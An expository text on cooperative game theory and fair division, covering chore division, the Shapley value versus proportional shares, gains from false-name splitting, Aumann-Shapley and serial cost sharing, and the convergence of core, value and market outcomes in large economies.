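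These failures depend on complementary goods. If the agents' values are additive, agents spend some of their tokens on the new goods instead of the old ones. Prices of the old goods therefore cannot rise, so everyone can still buy what they had before, and the market is resource monotonic. More generally, Thomson reports that the market is monotonic in both resources and population if the goods are close enough substitutes. The same is true of Moulin's rule that divides the value of the goods by the Shapley value, if money is available and the goods are suitable substitutes.

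Bogomolnaia and Moulin use this as an argument against giving every agent the same fraction of the whole by its own measure. In their example, three agents share three goods. Each values a different good at 3 and the other two at 1, so each gets its favourite, which is 3/5 of the whole to that agent. A fourth good then arrives, which agents 2 and 3 value at 4 and agent 1 doesn't want. If agents 2 and 3 split it, each has only 5/9 of the new whole, less than agent 1's 3/5. To equalise the fractions, agent 1 has to give them part of its favourite good, and its value falls from 3 to 2.80. Under the market division, agent 1 still gets 3.

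### Dividing burdens

Agents often have to divide burdens, such as household chores or teaching duties. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) shows that burdens are much harder to divide than goods, even if an agent's disutility from several burdens is just the sum of its disutility from each. This is because an agent can avoid the same chore only once, whereas a market for ordinary goods doesn't limit how much of a good an agent may want. Treating the avoidance of a chore as a good therefore doesn't make the two problems equivalent.

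In a market for chores, each chore has a wage, and each agent must earn one token. Suppose laundry is a burden of 1 to Dana and 3 to Eli, and dishes are a burden of 2 to Dana and 1 to Eli. Three pairs of wages clear the market.

| Wages for laundry and dishes | Dana does | Eli does | Dana's burden | Eli's burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 4/3 | All the laundry, 1/4 of the dishes | 3/4 of the dishes | 1.5 | 0.75 |
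| 1 and 1 | All the laundry | All the dishes | 1 | 1 |
| 3/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 of the laundry | 1/3 of the laundry, all the dishes | 0.67 | 2 |

Doing half of each chore would be a burden of 1.5 to Dana and 2 to Eli. Compared with that split, Eli gets all the benefit in the first row and Dana gets all of it in the last. All three divisions are efficient and free of envy. With ten agents and eleven chores, there can be 1,023 market outcomes that differ in how well off the agents are. For goods with additive values, each agent is equally well off in every market outcome.

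Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that, with at least four agents and two chores, no rule that picks a single outcome can be efficient, free of envy and continuous. If such a rule is efficient and free of envy, a tiny change in how much the agents dislike the chores must sometimes cause a jump in somebody's burden.

An example shows why. Four agents share chores a and b.

| Burden of doing the whole chore | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
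|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chore a | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Chore b | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The efficient divisions without envy form three separate clusters:

1. Agent 1 does all of a and between 6% and 10% of b, and the others share the rest of b equally.
2. Agents 1 and 2 split a while agents 3 and 4 split b, or the agents do something that can be reached from this division by gradual changes.
3. Agent 4 does all of b and between 6% and 10% of a, and the others share the rest of a equally.

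Now suppose agents 3 and 4 gradually come to mind *a* less, until it is a burden of 0.9 to agent 3 and 2 to agent 4. The first cluster survives throughout and never touches the others, which disappear. A continuous rule must end in the first cluster, so it must have started there. But if agents 1 and 2 instead gradually come to mind *b* less, the same reasoning shows that the rule must have started in the third cluster, and it can't have started in both.

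The conflict over growth, which additive values avoid for goods, also returns with burdens. Resource monotonicity for burdens means that nobody should be worse off when there is *less* to do. Suppose chore a is a burden of 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, and chore b is the reverse. It is efficient for each agent to do the chore it minds less, which gives both a burden of 1. Any efficient rule must therefore give at least one of them a burden of 1 or less. Say it is agent 1.

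Chore a then shrinks to a ninth of its size. Half of the remaining work would be a burden of 13/18 to agent 2, so a rule that guarantees each agent a burden no heavier than half of the work can't make agent 2 do more than 13/18 of b. Agent 1 must do at least the other 5/18, which is a burden of 10/9. Agent 1 is therefore worse off because there is less work, and would have been better off concealing the reduction.

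A rule can be both efficient and continuous if the agents accept some envy. One such rule gives every agent the same fraction of the total burden, as that agent measures it. In the household, Dana would do 12/13 of the laundry and Eli would do everything else, so each would bear about 31% of the total. Agents who insist on continuity and no envy can split every chore equally, but this can be very wasteful. In the example with four agents, equal splitting gives burdens of 1.5, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.5, while splitting a between agents 1 and 2 and b between agents 3 and 4 would give each agent only 0.5.

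## Whether an agent may gain by splitting or merging

In most of the examples so far, the list of agents was fixed, but in practice agents can often change it. A firm can set up subsidiaries, two creditors can pool their claims, and someone who joins a venture online can open several accounts. If a rule gives more to agents that do this, the extra comes from the other agents' shares.

### The dispute over the black hole

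In Wei Dai's black-hole pool, which is worth the square of its total mass, Shapley shares are proportional to mass. Each pair of agents, with masses a and b, creates a surplus of 2ab, which they split equally. An agent with mass m therefore gets m² plus m times everybody else's mass, which equals m times the total mass.

A reader asked whether the Shapley value and proportional division also agree for other functions. Wei Dai tried the cube with two agents, A and B, and found that they don't. The Shapley value gives the first agent A³ + 1.5A²B + 1.5AB², while proportional division gives it A³ + 2A²B + AB². Another participant then worked out when they do agree. If u(x) is the value of x units, the Shapley shares of two agents are proportional only if

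(A + B) [u(A) − u(B)] = (A − B) u(A + B)

for all A and B. Differentiating both sides with respect to B at B = 0 gives A u′(A) = 2u(A) − A u′(0), and the solutions have the form u(x) = px + qx². The square happens to belong to this family, so the agreement in the original example was luck.

Wei Dai doubted the Shapley value because it sometimes lets two agents raise their joint share by passing matter to each other before the division, which they shouldn't be able to do. One participant conceded that agents could game the Shapley value but argued that it treats all their possible groupings alike. That is true, but it doesn't help an agent outside the group that games it.

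### Splitting in the cube pool

In the cube pool, agents 1, 2 and 3 put in 1, 2 and 3 units, and the Shapley value gives them 40, 74 and 102 of the 216. Suppose agent 3 splits its units among several names and collects all their shares.

| How agent 3 presents its 3 units | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 40 | 74 | 102 |
| Two names, with 1 and 2 units | 38 | 70 | 108 |
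| Three names, with 1 unit each | 37 | 68 | 111 |
| Very many names with tiny amounts | 35.5 | 65 | 115.5 |

The gain comes from the surplus that needs three parties. Suppose an agent holds a + b units and an outsider holds c. Expanding the cube produces a term 6abc. If the agent uses one name, it shares this term equally with the outsider and gets 3abc. If it puts a and b under separate names, the term is divided equally among three names, two of which are the agent's, so it gets 4abc. Splitting therefore gains the agent a × b × (everyone else's units), which for agent 3 is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

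This gain is positive whatever names the others use. If extra names cost nothing, every agent will split as finely as it can, and the shares will be 36, 72 and 108. These are the proportional shares, even though the official rule is the Shapley value. Agents 1 and 2 would have preferred that nobody split, but neither gains by being the only one to refuse. Agent 1, for example, would get 33.5 instead of 36 if it alone kept a single name.

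Agents can also gain by transferring units to each other, without inventing new agents. Agents 1 and 3 initially get 142 together. If agent 3 gives one of its units to agent 1, all three agents have 2 units and get 72 each, so the pair gets 144 and agent 2's share falls by 2. Agent 3's own share falls by 30 and agent 1's rises by 32, so a side payment of 31 from agent 1 to agent 3 leaves each of them better off by 1.

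In other games, agents gain by merging. The two owners of left gloves get 1/6 each under the Shapley value because agent 3 can trade with either one. If they pose as a single agent, they get 1/2 instead of 1/3. But in the parliament with two parties of 48 seats and four of one seat, the four small parties have 0.4 of the power between them, and as a single party they would have only a third. Whether splitting or merging is better depends on the game, because being small and replaceable can hurt agents or help them.

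### Why proportional division resists this

A rule is reallocation-proof if no group of agents can change its total share by moving contributions among its members. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2003) describes all such rules for three or more agents. It covers bankrupt estates, where the amount to be divided does not depend on the claims, and pools like this one, where it depends on the total contribution. It proves that proportional division is the only reallocation-proof rule that is efficient, never assigns a negative share, and gives nothing to an agent that contributes nothing. Barry O'Neill and others had proved versions of this for particular problems since 1982.

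The proof is short when there is one kind of contribution:

1. If the other agents move units among themselves, their joint share stays the same. By efficiency, so does agent i's. Its share can therefore depend only on its own contribution and the total. Write it as gᵢ(x), with the total held constant.
2. Suppose i has x units and j has y. Together they must get what they would get if i had x + y and j had nothing, so gᵢ(x) + gⱼ(y) = gᵢ(x + y). Setting x = 0 shows that gᵢ and gⱼ are the same function, g.
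3. So g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), and the only functions that satisfy this without ever going negative are straight lines through zero. Shares are proportional.

The second step needs a third agent to hold the remaining units. With only two agents, every efficient rule divides the whole amount between them, so it passes the test trivially.

Allowing negative shares adds only rules whose shares vary without limit over any range of contributions, however small. Dropping the condition about agents that contribute nothing matters more, because it admits equal division and any fixed mixture of equal and proportional division. Moulin characterised these mixtures for claims problems in 1987, partly by requiring that nobody lose when there is more to divide. Ju and colleagues show that his result doesn't need this requirement. If the rule must also give consistent results when the estate turns out smaller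 than promised (composition down), only equal division and proportional division remain.

Under equal division, existing agents cannot gain by transferring units of contribution among themselves, but an agent can gain by adding names. In the cube pool, agent 3 gets 72 under one name and 108 under two, 54 for each. A false name is a new agent to which the owner has transferred part of its contribution, and it brings in nothing extra only if the rule gives agents nothing just for being listed.

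The theorem also has consequences outside joint ventures. Suppose a society of three or more people redistributes its income, leaves nobody with a negative amount and never makes anyone better off for giving income away. If no group can gain by shifting income among its members, everybody must pay the same tax rate and receive a grant that doesn't depend on how the total income is spread. Any progressive tax therefore gives some group a reason to move income on paper. Bayes' rule is also proportional. When evidence eliminates some possibilities, the rule divides a total probability of 1 among those that remain in proportion to their earlier probabilities, so an event's new probability doesn't depend on how finely we list the cases inside it.

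Proportional division isn't necessarily fairer when everyone knows the agents' identities, because it violates balanced contributions, the requirement that two agents lose equally from each other's departure. In the cube pool, agent 1 would lose 27 if agent 3 left, and agent 3 would lose 33 if agent 1 left. Under the Shapley value both lose 30. Balanced contributions can't hold here together with the requirement that no agent gain by splitting or merging, since the first, with efficiency, singles out the Shapley value, and the second, with the remaining conditions, singles out proportional shares. Three partners who have known each other for years could reasonably care more about balance, but a fund that accepts deposits from strangers must give priority to preventing gains from splitting or merging.

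### Ever smaller units

When agents contribute different kinds of things, reallocation-proofness determines less of the division. If some agents bring land and others labour, the theorem of Ju and colleagues still requires the agents who brought land to divide the part for land in proportion to what they brought. But it doesn't determine how much goes to land and how much to labour. We can use the Shapley value to determine this if we cut all the contributions into tiny pieces and treat each piece as an agent.

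Take one kind of contribution first, with f(M) the value of a pool of M units and f(0) = 0. The pieces arrive in random order. Let t be the fraction of the pieces ahead of a particular one. It is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and because the pieces are so many, those ahead amount to almost exactly tM units. The piece therefore adds about f′(tM) per unit of its size, and on average it gets

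∫₀¹ f′(tM) dt = f(M)/M per unit.

This is the Aumann-Shapley value, named after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, whose 1974 book developed the theory. With one kind of contribution, it is proportional division. In the cube pool, a unit that arrives at time t adds 3 × (6t)² = 108t², which averages 36.

This works well even if the pieces are unequal and not infinitely small. In the cube pool, if no agent holds more than δ units, each gets within δM/2 of 36 per unit. When the largest holding is 0.01 units, the Shapley value and proportional division differ by at most 0.03 per unit.

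With several inputs, the pieces that arrive early contain nearly the same fraction t of every input. The pool grows along a straight line from nothing to the full totals x₁, …, xₖ, which mathematicians call the diagonal. A unit of input j therefore gets

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ (tx₁, …, txₖ) dt,

where F is the value of the pool. This is the diagonal formula.

Suppose F = x²y, with 3 units of x and 4 units of y, so the pool is worth 36. At time t, one more unit of x adds 2 × 3t × 4t = 24t², which averages 8. One more unit of y adds (3t)² = 9t², which averages 3. The owners of x get 3 × 8 = 24 and the owners of y get 4 × 3 = 12. Giving everyone the marginal contribution at full size would require 72 + 36 = 108, three times the pool.

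| Owners of x | Owners of y | x gets | y gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 18 | 18 |
| Two, with 1.5 units each | One | 21 | 15 |
| One | Very many | 18 | 18 |
| Very many | One | 24 | 12 |
| Very many | Very many | 24 | 12 |

Splitting benefits the owner of x but has no effect on the owner of y. Each part of the output combines two units of x with one of y, so if all three units are held under separate names, x receives two thirds. No combination contains two units of y, so holding them under separate names does not change y's share.

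The diagonal formula removes the incentive to split or merge, because it gives 8 for each unit of x and 3 for each unit of y no matter who owns them. An agent can still gain by passing off y as x if nobody checks.

### Where the value exists

For a continuum of agents, Neyman defines a value as a rule that is linear, symmetric and efficient, and that gives no group a negative amount when adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. No such rule covers every game of this kind, so researchers look for classes of games where exactly one exists. One class, pNA, contains the games in which a coalition's worth is a smooth function of how much it holds of each of finitely many inputs. Another, bv′NA, includes games in which the worth jumps suddenly, as when a motion passes once it has 60% of the votes.

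Uniqueness comes from symmetry. Suppose worth depends on the amount of a single input. Any reshuffling of the agents that preserves the amount each group holds leaves the game unchanged, so it can't change the shares either. Each group's share must therefore be a constant times its amount, and efficiency determines the constant. Symmetry thus leads to proportional shares in a continuum, as reallocation-proofness does among a few agents. Linearity extends uniqueness to sums of such games, and a continuity argument covers the rest of the class.

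Neyman reports that if worth is a smooth function of the inputs, the ordinary Shapley values of finite games approach the diagonal formula as the largest agent shrinks. In voting games with a single quota, the power of any group of small voters also approaches its share of the votes.

Relying on the diagonal has some odd consequences. Suppose a law needs 60% in one house and two thirds in another, each with very many small voters. If voters join in random order, support in the two houses rises almost in step. Both houses reach 60% at about the same time, but the law does not pass until the second reaches two thirds, so the members of the second house get all the power. If both houses require 60%, the finite approximations have no common limit.

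The same happens when three inputs are useful only in equal amounts, so that the scarcest determines the output. Along the diagonal all three are equally scarce, so the function has a kink there and no derivative. Jean-François Mertens extended the formula to such games by averaging over small random deviations from the diagonal. But the ordinary Shapley value of a large finite group may be far from the value his formula gives, depending on how the owners of each input have divided it up.

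### Telephone bills

*Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (Billera, Heath and Raanan, 1978) applies the Aumann-Shapley value to an actual case. An organisation buys telephone service in bulk, and many small users must pay for it at rates that are fair and cover the whole cost. The paper treats the users as a continuum and bases their charges on the value of the game.

Suppose a phone tariff charges 10 cents a minute for the first 10,000 minutes and 4 cents a minute after that, and the organisation uses 40,000 minutes, for a bill of $2,200. Charging everyone the marginal price of 4 cents would raise only $1,600. Under the Aumann-Shapley value, a minute has a one-in-four chance of falling in the expensive part, so it costs 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 cents, which covers the bill exactly. With one kind of call, this is the average cost. The diagonal formula is useful when several kinds of call,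 such as daytime and evening calls, share the same lines and have no separate average costs.

*Allocation of Shared Costs* later proved that exactly one procedure for setting costs per unit has four desirable properties. Charging per unit also makes splitting pointless, because a department pays the same whether it has one account or ten.

### Serial sharing

However, when each further unit costs more than the last, a price equal to the average cost lets heavy users push up the price for everyone. *Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) proposes a formula that protects light users. The formula ranks the n agents by demand, from q₁ up to qₙ, and uses the cost function C.

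1. The agent with the lowest demand pays 1/n of the cost of nq₁, as if everyone had asked for that amount.
2. The next agent pays the same, plus 1/(n − 1) of the extra cost of raising all the remaining agents to q₂.
3. The formula continues in this way, with agents dropping out when the level reaches their demand.

Suppose the cost is the square of total demand and three agents want 1, 2 and 3 units. If each wanted 1 unit, the cost would be 9, so the lightest user pays 3. Raising the other two to 2 units increases the cost from 9 to 25, which adds 8 to each of their bills. The heaviest user's third unit raises the cost from 25 to 36, and that user pays the whole increase. The bills are 3, 11 and 22, compared with 6, 12 and 18 at average cost. If the heaviest user now wants 10 units, the other two still pay 3 and 11, whereas at average cost they would pay 13 and 26.

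Agents therefore choose their demands more sensibly. Take two users for whom each unit is worth 12, with the same cost function. If they pay average cost, each ends up asking for 4 units, since part of the cost of an extra unit falls on the other user. Each gets service worth 48, pays 32 and is 16 better off. Under serial sharing, each asks for 3 units, pays 18 and is 18 better off, which is the best the two could do.

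Moulin and Shenker prove more generally that if agents have convex preferences, repeatedly ruling out inferior demands leaves only one outcome. No group can improve on that outcome by coordinating its demands, and no other smooth mechanism has a unique equilibrium for all such preferences.

These guarantees assume a fixed group of agents. A heavy user can get the protection meant for light users by splitting into several accounts. Suppose the user who wants 3 units splits into two accounts, with demands of 1 and 2. The bills for demands of 1, 1, 2 and 2 are 4, 4, 14 and 14, so the user pays 18 in total instead of 22. With three accounts of 1 unit each, the user pays 15. With many tiny accounts, the total falls towards 9, which is what 3 units would cost if nobody else used the service.

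### Three methods and four axioms

Serial sharing and the Aumann-Shapley value both extend to agents who supply or demand different goods. So does the Shapley-Shubik method, which applies the Shapley formula to what each coalition's contributions would produce (or its demands would cost) on their own. All three are additive methods of the kind that Moulin links to claims rules, and they differ only in how the agents' units enter the pool:

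- Shapley-Shubik adds one agent's whole contribution at a time and averages over all orders.
- Serial sharing adds every agent's units at the same speed until that agent has no more.
- Aumann-Shapley adds units in proportion to the final totals, so that everybody finishes together.

Suppose A supplies x units of one input, B supplies y units of another, and together they produce 16xy/(x + y). B always supplies 1 unit.

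| Method | A supplies 1 unit, output 8 | A supplies 3 units, output 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |
| Serial | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 8, B gets 4 |
| Aumann-Shapley | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 9 |

Under Aumann-Shapley, A loses by contributing more, because the extra units make A's input plentiful and lower its price per unit from 4 to 1. A would do better by withholding two units.

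Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, show that some defect of this kind is unavoidable. They consider methods that are additive in the cost function and satisfy a dummy axiom, which exempts agents whose demands never affect the cost. To these they add four more axioms:

- Scale invariance: measuring one good in different units changes nobody's share.
- Demand monotonicity: an agent's share never falls when its own demand rises.
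- Average cost pricing: if the goods are all the same, shares are proportional to demands.
- Upper bound: if the goods are all the same, there is a natural cap on each agent's share, such as the total cost if everyone demanded as much as that agent.

| Method | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Average cost pricing | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | Yes | Yes | No | No |
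| Serial | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aumann-Shapley | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The axioms in each row determine which methods are possible. Demand monotonicity and the upper bound leave only serial sharing, while scale invariance and average cost pricing leave only Aumann-Shapley. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity leave only the methods that average over orders of arrival, including Shapley-Shubik, which weights all orders equally. No other combination of the four axioms is compatible with additivity and the dummy axiom.

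Failing scale invariance is a serious problem when the goods are different in kind. In the pool worth x²y, with 3 units of x and 4 kilograms of y, serial sharing gives each owner 18. If we measure y in half-kilograms, the 4 kilograms become 8 units, and the owner of x gets only 9. Serial sharing therefore makes most sense when the goods have a natural common unit, such as minutes on the same machine.

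Under additivity and the dummy axiom, no method can satisfy both average cost pricing and demand monotonicity. A method that resists splitting when contributions are identical in kind must be proportional in those cases, and the theorem implies that it will sometimes give an agent less for contributing more when contributions differ in kind. Anyone who accepts the two axioms therefore has to choose between a method that can reward splitting and one that can reward withholding. Shapley-Shubik is safer if a venture can check who its members are but not how much they are holding back. If it can measure contributions but not identify who made them, Aumann-Shapley is the safer choice.

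### False names

In an open venture, where anyone may join and nobody can tell who is behind an account, every efficient and symmetric rule sometimes lets an agent gain by splitting. Suppose two agents each hold half of a password that unlocks a prize of 1. They are interchangeable, so the rule gives each of them 1/2. If one agent cuts its half into two parts and registers them under different names, all three names are needed to unlock the prize. The names are interchangeable, so each gets 1/3 and the agent with two names collects 2/3. With k names it collects k/(k + 1).

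This argument applies to every efficient and symmetric rule that uses only the worths of coalitions, including the Shapley value and the nucleolus. The core doesn't solve the problem either, since it allows any division of the prize. Proportional division avoids the problem in the pool because it also uses the number of units under each name. There is no such number for half a password, or at least none that its owner couldn't inflate.

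Where the contributions have no natural measure, the venture has to charge for extra names, though the fee needn't be prohibitive. In the cube pool under the Shapley value, agent 3 can gain at most 6.75 from a second name, and each further name adds less than the one before. A fee of 7 per extra name would make splitting unprofitable for all three agents, whatever names the others used.

Fees and identity checks don't prevent merging. The two owners of left gloves could pose as one agent, or one could sell its glove to the other before the division. After the sale they don't have to lie, because the buyer is the only agent with a left glove.

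## Whether the rules agree when agents are very many

Many disagreements between the core, the Shapley value and the market arise because some agent is big enough to hold up a deal, and each rule rewards that power differently. If every agent is tiny, none has that power, and in a wide class of markets the three rules give the same shares.

### Landowners and workers

Suppose some people own land, others supply labour, and the harvest is

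F = 100 × √(land × labour).

There is one unit of land and one unit of labor in total, and together they produce a harvest of 100. Returns to scale are constant, so doubling both inputs doubles the harvest. There are so many workers that each is negligible, but the number of landowners varies.

| Number of landowners | Landowners' total in the core | Shapley value | Competitive market |
|---|---|---|---|
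| One | 50 to 100 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Two, with half the land each | 50 | 61.1 | 50 |
| Very many | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If a single landowner arrives when a fraction t of the workers are present, the harvest rises from nothing to 100√t. This increase averages 66.7 over all values of t from 0 to 1. The core requires that the landowner get at least 50, and it allows as much as the full harvest of 100 because the workers can grow nothing without land.

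With two landowners, the core already matches the market outcome. If the workers got only the 38.9 that the Shapley value gives them, one landowner and 83% of the workers would receive a total of 62.8 but could grow 64.4 on their own. The landowners therefore bid against each other for workers until the workers get 50. The Shapley value responds more slowly to this competition because it still includes the orders in which one landowner arrives first and is briefly the only source of land.

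When there are very many landowners and workers, the agents who arrive before any given worker are a large random sample of everyone. They hold nearly the same fraction of the land as of the labour, so they form a small copy of the whole economy. With constant returns, extra labour adds 50 per unit in the small copy, as it does in the whole economy. The diagonal formula averages over all orders of arrival, so it also gives 50 per unit.

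The core gives the same division for a different reason. In a core division, no agent can get more than its last-in contribution. These contributions total 50 for the land and 50 for the labour, which is the whole harvest, so each agent must get exactly its last-in contribution. Core divisions in large finite groups are close to this one. With 100 equal landowners and 100 equal workers, each agent's last-in contribution is 0.5013, so neither side can get more than 50.13.

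Neyman states the general theorem, which Aumann and Shapley proved in 1974. If a continuum game is smooth and has constant returns, and separate groups never lose by merging, the value is the only division in its core.

Aumann showed in 1964 that the core and the competitive allocations coincide for a continuum of traders who exchange goods without money. In 1975 he proved a similar result for Shapley's extension of the value to such economies. Hart's *Measure-Based Values of Market Games* states the general pattern as a "Value Principle": under perfect competition every value allocation is competitive, and the converse holds if the economy is smooth enough.

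The principle fails for Harsanyi's rival extension. In *Harsanyi Values of Large Economies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) construct a smooth economy whose only competitive equilibrium is not among its Harsanyi values, and small changes to the economy don't remove the discrepancy. This is a reason to prefer Shapley's extension for anyone who thinks a value should agree with the outcome of competition among small agents, but it could be a reason to prefer Harsanyi's for someone who wants a value to correct that outcome.

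Wooders and Zame (1987), in *Large Games Fair and Stable Outcomes*, go beyond ordinary markets to cover local public goods and clubs, as long as the agents have money. They don't require a large game to consist of copies of a small one. They show that in a sufficiently large game, the Shapley value gives every coalition its worth to within a small tolerance.

### A growing market for gloves

Shapley and Shubik compared competition, coalitional power and fair division as principles of distribution in a 1969 article, later translated as *Pure competition, the coalition force and the equitable sharing* (2013). Their results for a market in gloves show how quickly the Shapley value and the core converge as the whole market is copied. In the original market, with one right glove and two left ones, the Shapley value gives the scarce right glove 2/3 of the benefit from the pair.

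| Right gloves | Left gloves | Right-glove owners' share, Shapley value | Right-glove owners' share, core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.733 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.774 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.882 | 1 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.982 | 1 |

An arriving right glove makes a new pair if more left gloves than right gloves have arrived before it. In a large market with twice as many left gloves as right ones, this is almost certain except for the first few arrivals, so a right glove's share tends to 1 as the market grows.

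The outcome is different if the surplus of left gloves stays fixed while the market grows. With 100 right gloves and 101 left ones, the Shapley value gives the right-glove owners a share of about 0.54, which tends to 1/2 as the numbers rise, while the core still gives them everything. If two more people with right gloves join, the core gives everything to the left-glove owners.

Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt (2005), in *The Asympotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game*, work out what happens in between. Let u be the surplus of left gloves divided by the square root of the total number of gloves. In a large market, the Shapley value of a left glove approaches

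(1/√(2π)) ∫₀^∞ [x² / (u² + x²)] e^(−x²/2) dx.

In a market of a million gloves, the value gives a left glove about 0.44 if there is a surplus of 100 left gloves, 0.17 if the surplus is 1,000 and 0.08 if it is 2,000. Liggett and his co-authors think this gradual change makes the value the better solution, and they call the core's sudden jumps "preposterous" as predictions for a market with a million sellers. They have a point, since the core's answer relies on somebody discovering which side has one glove too many. But the example also shows that "a large market" is ambiguous. A continuum model contains only proportions, so a surplus of 1,000 in a million counts as no surplus in the limit, even though it reduces the left-glove owners' share by more than half.

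Unlike gloves of one kind, buyers and sellers often aren't interchangeable. In *The equilibrium-value convergence for the multiple-partners game*, Luo, Pérez-Castrillo and Sun (2024) consider markets in which each pair of partners can produce a different surplus and each agent can have several partners. They prove that the Shapley value converges to a competitive outcome as the market is copied more and more times.

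In a market with one seller and two buyers who value the seller's object at 10 and 6, the Shapley value gives the seller 6, the first buyer 3 and the second buyer 1. This division isn't stable, because the seller and the first buyer get 9 together but could make 10 on their own. In a market with very many copies of all three agents, the shares approach 8, 2 and 0.

The division is stable only if the second buyer gets nothing. A seller never has to accept less than 6 because that buyer offers 6, and in the small market the buyer receives a share under the Shapley value for this influence. In the large market, each such buyer is replaceable and gets nothing.

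### Tastes without gaps

No envy leads to the market too, but for this the agents' tastes must vary, and a large number of agents isn't enough. Suppose each agent spends a fraction a of its budget on rice and the rest on beans, because its utility is

a ln(rice) + (1 − a) ln(beans).

In an efficient division, everyone trades off rice against beans at the same prices. An agent's income is the value of its bundle at these prices. If half the agents have a = 0.4 and the other half have a = 0.6, one half can have an income 8.4% higher than the other without causing envy, because the richer half's bundles have the wrong mix of rice and beans for the poorer half. This is true however many agents there are.

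More varied tastes leave less room for inequality.

| Tastes present between 0.4 and 0.6 | Largest income gap without envy |
|---|---|
| 2, at the ends | 8.4% |
| 3, evenly spaced | 4.1% |
| 21, evenly spaced | 0.4% |
| Every value | 0 |

Doubling the number of steps from one end to the other cuts the gap allowed at each step to about a quarter, so the total gap halves.

The limit has a short proof if bundles change smoothly with tastes. Let x(t) be the bundle of an agent with taste t. Without envy, this agent likes x(t) at least as much as the bundles of agents with slightly different tastes. A small move from x(t) to a neighbour's bundle therefore can't raise or lower its utility to first order. Efficiency makes its trade-offs between goods match the common prices p, so such a move can't change the cost of the bundle to first order either:

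p · x′(t) = 0.

Everyone's bundle therefore costs the same, and the division is the equal-income market allocation. Hal Varian proved a version of this in 1976, and Paul Champsaur and Guy Laroque developed the result in 1981. The proof compares only agents with similar tastes. Cato (2010) confirms that, in a continuum of agents with connected preferences, an efficient division is the equal-income market allocation if no agent envies another with similar tastes.

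"Connected" means that any two agents are linked by a path of gradually changing tastes, each held by some agent. Hammond's *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (2004) gives the exact conditions and adds a parallel result in which honest reporting of tastes replaces no envy. The two requirements are closely related because an agent too small to affect prices can gain by misreporting its tastes only if it prefers the bundle meant for someone else.

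Real tastes may come in clusters. If half the heirs to an estate want to farm it and half want to sell it, a division in which no heir envies another may still leave a substantial income gap between the two groups.

### Comparing oneself with a group

Zhou (1992), in *Strictly fair allocations in large exchange economies*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming a continuum of tastes, by strengthening the fairness test. A division is strictly fair if it is efficient and no agent prefers the average bundle of any coalition to its own. Zhou proves that in large economies with differentiable utilities, the strictly fair divisions are exactly the equal-income market allocations.

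In the earlier example with tastes of 0.4 and 0.6, if the second kind of agent has 2% more income, no agent envies any other individual. But an agent with a taste of 0.4 would prefer the average bundle of a group in which 90% share its taste and 10% are of the richer kind. At prices of 1, its own bundle is 0.4 of rice and 0.6 of beans, while the group's average is about 0.421 of rice and 0.581 of beans.

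This works for any income gap. An average bundle that includes only a few richer agents is close to the poorer agent's own bundle but costs slightly more. Since prices match the poorer agent's own trade-offs, a small enough step towards a more expensive bundle always makes that agent better off.

Nobody has the average bundle, which is the obvious objection to the comparison. Donnini and Pesce (2021), in *Fairness and Formation Rules of Coalitions*, interpret the comparison as a wish to join the group and receive what its members get on average. That is a weaker complaint than envy of a real person, because the group might not share equally with a newcomer. They also show that Zhou's result still holds if agents compare themselves only with coalitions below some size, but can fail if they consider only coalitions above some size. A rule that ignores complaints about small groups may therefore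 allow unequal incomes.

When all agents start with equal amounts of every good, these divisions also make up the core. This isn't true in small groups. In the earlier example where A wants only rice and C and D want only beans, D gives its rice away and ends up envying C, yet no coalition can do better by leaving.

With three copies of each agent, one A and all three Ds can do better by sharing only what they start with, which is 4/3 kg of each good in total. If A takes the rice and the Ds split the beans equally, A gets 4/3 kg of rice instead of 1 kg, and each D gets 4/9 kg of beans instead of 1/3 kg. Extra copies give the badly treated agents more potential partners, so there are fewer unequal divisions that no group can improve on by itself.

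Donnini and Pesce report that the core and the market still coincide even with a few large traders, provided that there are at least two and they are all identical, or that each has a group of small traders just like it. The case with two landowners meets the first condition.

### The agent with average tastes

Egalitarian equivalence is an exception to this agreement. Cato (2020), in *Compatibility of egalitarian equivalence and envy-freeness in a continuum-agent economy*, proves that when tastes vary continuously, an efficient division can't be both envy-free and egalitarian equivalent except in a very special case. With the utility function above, such a division exists only if all the agents have the same taste.

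The reason is visible in the formulas. Efficiency and no envy require the equal-income market. With prices and incomes of 1, an agent with taste a then gets the utility

a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a),

which is a curved function of a. Its utility from any fixed reference bundle z is a ln(z₁) + (1 − a) ln(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of rice and beans. This is a straight line in a, and it can meet the curve at two points at most. Agents with tastes of 0.4 and 0.6 are both indifferent between their own bundles and 0.51 units of each good, but an agent with a taste of 0.5 gets only 0.5 units of each.

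(With three goods the argument is less clean, though Cato still finds the condition very restrictive.)

The agent in the middle gains least from trade because its tastes are closest to those of the market as a whole. Whether it deserves compensation is therefore as open a question with a billion agents as with three. The no-envy test favours the market, but this settles the question only for people who think no envy is the right test.

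### Kinks

Smoothness matters because a kink can let several prices clear the market. With equal numbers of left and right gloves, any price between 0 and 1 clears the market, and all these outcomes are in the core, however large the market is. The value still exists and gives each side half. *Values of Non-Differentiable Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Hart, 1977) shows that value allocations remain competitive without smoothness, but in the glove market most competitive allocations are not value allocations.

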